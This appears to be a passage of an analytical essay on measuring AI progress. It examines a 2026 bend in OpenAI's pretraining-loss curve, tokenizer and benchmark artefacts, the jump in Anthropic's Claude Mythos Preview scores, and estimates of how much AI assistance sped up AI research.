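L(t) = a − 0.022 × t − 0.134 × max(0, t − t₀)

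where t₀ is February 2026. Before that date the last term is zero and the loss falls by 0.022 a year. Afterwards the two slopes add up to 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. In terms of the typical probability of the right token, this is a relative gain of about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it. The fit leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model.

A fit like this estimates four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and a date) from at most 13 points, so it is sensitive to the analysts' choices. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR estimates the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

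The slow early rate averages two very different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, more than the fitted line falls in three years, and then hardly moved until GPT-5.2. Leaving out GPT-3.5 would flatten the early line and make the acceleration look even larger, although the 2026 data would be the same.

The 13 points also probably represent fewer than 13 pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have identical losses, so they very likely share a base model. Releasing several products built on one base model adds points to the flat stretch of the chart but no new information about pretraining. The chart also places models by release date, so an idea from 2024 doesn't affect it until OpenAI trains and releases a model that uses the idea.

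### Could the test have produced the bend?

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out text is small. Every model reads the same text, however, so much of the luck in choosing it cancels when one model is compared with another. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the text has 100,000 tokens and that two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 0.5. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the difference in average loss would be

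0.5 / √100,000 ≈ 0.0016

Tokens in the same file are related, so the true error would be larger, perhaps by several times. The difference of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could easily be noise, but the fall of 0.144 from GPT-4o to the model at 0.76 is too large to be noise.

The tokenizer is a more serious concern. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k and GPT-4o a newer one called o200k, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens to choose from, so it tends to cut a text into fewer, longer pieces, each of them harder to predict. Suppose it produces 95 tokens where the old one produced 100. The total surprise for that stretch of text is then:

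- **GPT-4:** 100 × 0.91 = 91.0
- **GPT-4o:** 95 × 0.904 = 85.9

Measured per token of the old tokenizer, GPT-4o's loss would be 0.859, an improvement of 0.051 rather than the 0.006 in the record. If the record wasn't corrected for the change of tokenizer, it therefore hides progress between 2023 and 2024 and exaggerates the later acceleration. But the change can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Reporting the loss per character of text would remove the problem.

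Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. One of Ord's reasons is that OpenAI tested its models on code, which developers have emphasised more in training recent models. Loss on code could therefore fall much faster than loss on other text.

Ivanov measured open models' losses on nine sets of text, three each of web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended. Models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well too, and his estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed loss was about the same whichever kind he used. Results from single data sets agreed less reliably, and OpenAI's record rests on a single codebase. A company's own code may also be unusual. For example, if AI models wrote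 some of it, later models from the same company might predict it easily because they write in a similar way.

OpenAI could test Ord's objection without further training by scoring the same 13 base models on recent web text. If the bend appeared there too, more training on code could not be the main cause.

### Two years of research arriving at once

gw's catch-up explanation fits the timing of the bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw adds that OpenAI could also use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves time for a few larger runs in succession, possibly overlapping.

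The averages fit this account. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to November 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 to about 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year. That is twice the rate before METR's break and a quarter of the rate after it. If research had continued at a steady pace while the large runs failed, a record of released models would understate progress at first and overstate it later.

The same curve would result if research had become faster in 2026, whether because AI systems helped or because OpenAI moved more people and chips to pretraining. gw does not claim to have ruled this out, but thinks METR should have included the catch-up explanation in its analysis. A backlog can only be used once, so if catch-up explains the recent rate, progress should slow when the backlog runs out. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about a year and a half at the long-run average, compared with about five months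 at the recent rate. The unreleased model's loss was below GPT-6.2's, so the fall had not stopped by November, but that model could have drawn on the same backlog.

### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. In an update reported by Techkoll, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept declining.

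We would expect this if OpenAI had a backlog and Anthropic did not. But OpenAI's backlog can't have made Anthropic's loss fall faster. If Anthropic's smaller acceleration is real, something else must have caused it, perhaps something that affected both companies.

METR warns that the two series use different data and can't be compared directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's text corresponds to a typical probability of 76% for the right token, compared with 40% for GPT-4o on OpenAI's text. That gap may exist because Anthropic's text is more repetitive or uses smaller tokens, rather than because Claude was better at prediction. Falls in loss aren't comparable either, because the same improvement can be much harder to achieve on one text than on another. Only the timing of a bend in the curves can be compared, and only if each company kept its test text and tokenizer the same.

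Kaplan also responded to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects that large-scale RL has greatly increased capability with almost no change in loss, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 illustrates. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that a limit would encourage laboratories to get more out of RL, which brings its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

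A limit would also make the loss record less reliable as evidence, because it is easy to raise a model's loss without weakening the model. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A high loss is reasonable evidence of a weak base model as long as companies have no reason to make their losses look bad, but it might not be under a limit.

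### Why the capability scores did not bend

According to Techkoll, METR found no break in capability scores matching pretraining's apparent sharp speedup in 2026, either on the ECI or on its own METR Capability Index (MCI). nostalgebraist places OpenAI's acceleration on the ECI earlier, in mid-to-late 2024, when its pretraining loss was nearly flat.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models differ in a second way, in how well they use additional output tokens. Some models can turn a long chain of reasoning into a better answer, while others gain little from writing more. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so both kinds of progress raise their scores. METR's research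 notes get less review than its reports.

On this account, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more through pretraining in 2026. A simple version of the idea is

capability = (contribution of the base model) + (contribution of extra tokens)

If the second term grew quickly at first and the first term grew quickly later, the total could rise at a steady rate throughout.

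GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o for a loss 0.028 lower. As a rough calculation, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would then be worth about 56 points a year. Ivanov gives Epoch AI's estimate of the frontier trend as 16.6 points a year. At the GPT-4.5 rate, the index should have started rising much faster even if models had stopped getting better at using tokens in February 2026. So if a given fall in loss was worth as much in 2026 as before, the balance between the two skills can't explain the mismatch on its own.

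It may have been worth much less. The 10 points come from one pair of models, and GPT-4.5 may have differed from GPT-4o in post-training as well as in its base model. If Ord is right about code, part of the recent fall in loss wouldn't carry over to the other subjects the ECI covers. The relationship also may not be linear. Reasoning may let a model correct many of the mistakes that a better base model would avoid, in which case the two improvements overlap.

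An index that tracks the best model from any company can miss an acceleration at a company that is behind. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has since taken the lead on the ECI that OpenAI held after 2024. OpenAI's pretraining could therefore have improved quickly without raising the overall frontier much. There were also only about ten months of releases after February 2026 in which a break could appear.

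One could test METR's idea by running OpenAI's models from several years on the same tasks with a fixed limit on output tokens. With a tight limit, scores should depend mostly on the base model and rise faster in 2026, as the loss curve suggests, but that acceleration should disappear with a generous limit. The tight limit would still have to let a model finish an ordinary answer, or the test would mainly measure brevity.

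### Compute, data and algorithms

A better base model can come from more computing power, better training text, or better algorithms, a term that covers the network's design and the method of training it. Loss alone can't separate these. Researchers often describe the relationship with a formula like this one:

L = L∞ + A × (E × C)^(−α)

C is the amount of compute, E is how efficiently the developer uses it, and L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. A and α are constants. E and C appear only as a product, so using ten times as much compute lowers the loss by the same amount as making the recipe ten times as efficient.

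Take the fall from 0.904 to 0.76, and suppose that α is 0.1 and L∞ is 0.5. The removable part of the loss falls from 0.404 to 0.26, which requires E × C to rise by a factor of

(0.404 / 0.26)^(1/0.1) ≈ 82

If OpenAI used ten times as much compute, the remaining factor of about 8 came from better data and algorithms. With L∞ at 0.4 instead, the total factor is only about 29, of which data and algorithms account for a factor of about 3. These constants are invented, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the right ones or how much compute it used. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Extra compute would explain the fall if the newer models lay on the same curve as the older ones, while newer models below that curve would mean OpenAI had become more efficient.

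Efficiency then has to be divided between data and algorithms, which Patel and Han (2026) did with public materials in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained small models with different pairings of recipe and collection, a larger version of the two-by-two comparison in the first section. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because training on different collections suits a model to different texts. They trained with several random seeds to reduce noise.

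At 10^19 operations, using the newer text had the same effect as increasing compute 12.0 times, and using the newer recipes had the same effect as increasing it 3.7 times. If the two factors multiply, the total is about 44 times, and the newer text accounts for about two-thirds of that on a logarithmic scale.

The benchmarks may overstate the gain from data, since most of them are multiple-choice tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models owed much of their lead on MMLU to practice with that kind of question. If recent text collections contain more questions and answers, some of the factor of 12 may come from training on the test task. The experiment also used only about 10^19 operations, and its results may not hold at the scale of GPT-3, which used about 30,000 times as much computing.

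They may fail to hold in a particular direction, because some algorithms help more as training compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM, described in the first section, is a real example. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured historical progress in pretraining algorithms came from scale-dependent changes.

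This makes the split between computing and algorithms depend on the order, as in the first section's example. In Davidson's invented case, a company moves from an ordinary network at 10^20 operations to a mixture of experts at 10^25. The total gain is equivalent to 400,000 times the original computing:

| Change made first | Credit to algorithms | Credit to computing |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm** | 1.1 times | about 364,000 times |
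| **Computing** | 4 times | 100,000 times |

A small-scale experiment measures something like the first row. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated recipes whose advantages appear only in large runs, although the effect of data can also depend on scale.

Davidson asks whether AI systems could keep improving AI through better algorithms alone, with no growth in computing power. Past progress would be a misleading guide to this if much of it depended on growing computing power. He concludes that the error is probably small for measurements made inside AI companies, because he guesses that they measure algorithmic progress every few months. Computing power would grow little between measurements, so the companies would compare each new algorithm with the old one at nearly the same scale. He asks them to publish their data so that others can check.

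Scale dependence is also relevant to gw's explanation. If OpenAI developed algorithms that help mainly in large runs, it would have seen little benefit while its attempts to scale up were failing. The first successful run would then have gained from the extra compute, the accumulated research and their interaction all at once. Loss could therefore fall steeply even if the research had never sped up.

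## Claude Mythos Preview: a jump above trend with several explanations

Pretraining loss tracks a single layer, but most measures of progress come from finished models, where any layer could be responsible for a jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected partners for cyber defence, scored well above the trend of earlier Claude models on Anthropic's own capability scale. There are at least five explanations for this jump. Some concern which layer improved, and others concern whether people or AI systems made the improvement.

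### Measuring the jump

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the scale, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). AECI applies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and tests link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic used each Claude model's best score across reasoning and effort settings, and left out models that did not advance its frontier.

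To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fitted one line to the models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio depended heavily on where it put the break:

| Break placed at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.5** | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| **Opus 4.6** | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

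The earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later ones. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos is the only later model, and Anthropic announced the two 61 days apart. Because that is only a sixth of a year, each additional point in Mythos's score adds about 6 points a year to the slope and 0.4 to the ratio. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio about 2.9. With the break at Opus 4.5, the later line covers more than four months and is also fitted to Opus 4.6, which was close to the old trend.

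Mythos's score was itself uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. In the ECI's formula, a model's ability on one benchmark is

C = D + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Raising a score from 50% to 51% adds 0.04/α to the estimated ability, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70/α, about 18 times as much. So when a model gets nearly everything right, a few wrongly marked questions can change its estimated ability a lot.

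Anthropic checked whether the bend could be an artifact of the method. It refitted the scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every model looked like a break from the trend when it was new. It also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models. It concluded that the trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend varied significantly with these choices.

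### Opus 4.7, nine days later

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. In the model's system card, a line fitted to the scores of the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it, which is within the error bars.

Opus 4.7 was not well above the trend line, as it should have been if something had raised the scores of all new Claude models equally, such as a company-wide improvement in training or an easier set of tests. This suggests that Mythos had something Opus 4.7 lacked. But the two models may differ in size, data and post-training, and Anthropic has not said how. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos's answers, in which case Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the old trend without Mythos.

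The explanations make different predictions about the models that came later:

| Explanation | What the claim is about | Prediction for later models |
|---|---|---|
| **A larger base model** | A layer: pretraining | One jump, then the old slope from a higher level |
| **RL at scale** | A layer: post-training | A steeper line that stays roughly straight |
| **Benchmark selection** | A layer: evaluation | A smaller acceleration on other tests |
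| **Human research advances** | Who did the research | Further jumps only if people keep finding comparable advances |
| **AI help with research** | Who did the research | A line that gets steeper as the assistants improve |

One claim of each kind can be true at the same time. For example, human researchers may have found a way to train a larger base model, or AI agents may have helped Anthropic scale up RL.

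### Which layer improved?

A larger base model would be the simplest explanation for the contrast with Opus 4.7. Leaked information placed Mythos in a new tier of models above Opus, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed from Anthropic's total compute that training it took around 10^27 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26. If both figures are right, Mythos used at least ten times as much training compute as most of the others. But Greenblatt's figure is speculative, and is roughly what the industry's long-run trend would predict. A larger base model should also have a clearly lower pretraining loss than Opus 4.7, whereas more RL alone would not lower that loss.

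nostalgebraist instead attributes Anthropic's acceleration to RL at scale, which on this account arrived later than at OpenAI. The argument starts from the two breaks mentioned in the section on reasoning models, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's slope on the public ECI roughly doubled once and was fairly straight before and after. If RL had doubled the pace of the whole frontier and AI agents had then doubled it again, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did originally, and it isn't. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were too weak to help much. nostalgebraist therefore asks why anyone should credit them with a similar acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic's slope is now steeper than OpenAI's, but it was already slightly steeper before either company's break.

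The timing doesn't fit perfectly. Anthropic's first model that could reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, appeared in early 2025, so the account holds only if Anthropic began this kind of RL then and waited until late in the year to scale it up. Opus 4.7 also fits the account poorly. If Anthropic's slope had doubled in late November 2025, a typical new model in mid-April should have been about 5 points above the old line, but Opus 4.7 was only 1 point above it. Part of the gap may have disappeared because Anthropic's fitted line included two models from after the supposed break, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Any explanation in which all Claude models began improving faster at that time has the same problem.

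Anthropic considers benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. A different but equally reasonable set of tests could give more or less weight to Mythos's strengths, such as cybersecurity. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, Mythos scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. An internal collection with many tests like this would place Mythos further above the trend than a collection of general-knowledge tests.

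The harness can matter just as much on a single task. One of Anthropic's automated research tests asks for a piece of code to be made faster. With the standard harness, the best speed-up was 190 times for Opus 4.6 and 399 times for Mythos. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times, so changing the harness raised the best speed-up more than changing the model did. These results are maximums and may be noisy, since the older Opus 4.5 had reached 252 times with the standard harness.

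### Who did the research?

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic calls the details "research-sensitive" and won't describe them, so readers can't tell whether the advances were in pretraining, post-training or both. It gave external reviewers more detail.

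Its other arguments are about whether AI could have doubled the pace of progress:

- **Timing.** Any AI help in building Mythos had to come from earlier models. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely only on 24 February, so its own effect on research would show up in later models.
- **Productivity.** In a staff survey, the average reported gain from using Mythos, compared with no AI at all, was about four times. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than two times, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.
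- **Closer inspection.** Staff made several early claims that Mythos had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic checked them, the contributions were real but smaller or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also noted that earlier research had found such estimates hard to calibrate.

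There was also evidence that Mythos could help with future research. An outside partner gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. Mythos found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the same four. But the problem was well defined and quick to check, unlike much research.

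### What later models showed

Scores from later models can distinguish a single jump from a lasting increase in pace. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates, which compare growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

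| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| **AECI, main estimate** | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| **AECI, other choices of analysis** | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| **With models from all developers** | 1.4 times |
| **METR's overall judgement** | about 2 times |

The overall judgement concerns well-specified tasks, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact of evaluation. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case adding the others' scores distorts the comparison.

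The interval alone doesn't rule out a single jump at Mythos. On the April scale, a year of growth at the old rate plus one jump of 5.8 points comes to

(13.6 + 5.8) / 13.6 ≈ 1.4 times the old rate

A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models would give a ratio of about 1.6, because the jump falls near the middle of the year. Either a single jump or a lasting acceleration could therefore produce a ratio well above 1.

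The individual scores are more informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos but otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out. Adding those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, but this doesn't mean that progress sped up further between the two estimates.

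The later data therefore support a lasting increase in pace more than a single jump. A larger base model may still explain much of the gap between Mythos and Opus 4.7, but it can't easily explain the faster pace over the whole year. METR is also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. RL at scale would produce a steeper but fairly straight line, while AI help with research would produce one that keeps getting steeper, and one year of noisy scores is not yet enough to tell them apart. Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, which suggests that RL was not the only layer to improve.

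### How much of the acceleration was due to AI?

METR's tentative estimate from the first section, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, applies only to the current pace. METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos, because Anthropic was explaining a model built by early 2026, while METR was describing the pace of research in October. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

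Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even the unredacted version might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

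Cotra estimates how much help researchers would need to produce the twofold acceleration. Training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall pace through research alone means algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra thinks the labour gain needed today may be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

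Anthropic's calculation in April implied that researchers would have to become about 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Suppose that overall progress speeds up by a factor of u^e when AI makes researchers u times as productive. If doubling the pace takes a 40-fold gain, e is 0.19, and making researchers 12 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.6. If a 10-fold gain is enough, e is 0.30 and the same 12-fold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the staff's estimate whether AI doubled the pace without knowing how strongly progress depends on labour.

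Anthropic and METR also described similar evidence differently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, but thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of progress only if AI caused it.

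### Research compute as a separate cause

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use computing power to run research experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand this research compute in proportion. Otherwise, the researchers would have more ideas than they could test. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

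software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose that AI makes researchers three times as productive and the company also triples its research compute. Relative to the starting pace, progress is then:

| | Original research compute | Three times the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI help** | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| **With AI help** | 1.83 | 3.00 |

On a logarithmic scale, the labour gain accounts for 55% of the increase and the extra compute for 45%. If AI help and the expansion of research compute together account for METR's 80%, AI's share is 0.55 × 80% = 44% and research compute's is 36%. Tadepalli says the conclusion that AI's share is below 50% doesn't depend on this formula.

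The reply relies on an incentive, not on a measurement of how much research compute Anthropic added. If chips were scarce, or if Anthropic needed them for customers and large training runs, it may have added less than the formula suggests, in which case AI's share would be higher.

The share of progress credited to AI also depends on whether the extra chips count as an effect of AI. In the example, removing the AI help but keeping the extra chips reduces progress from 3.00 to 1.64. But if the company bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, a company without AI help would not have them either, and its pace would be 1.00. Counting the chips as an effect of AI restores METR's 80%. For someone deciding whether to restrict research compute, however, it makes sense to count the chips separately, and Tadepalli argues that the result supports such restrictions.

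*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) discusses charts that OpenAI published in November about its own researchers. Their use of AI coding tools had grown by about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor showed a similar trend, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should give its researchers similar help. A flat count could also mean that each experiment has become larger or better chosen. Testing Tadepalli's argument directly would require knowing how much computing power Anthropic used for experiments before and after the acceleration.
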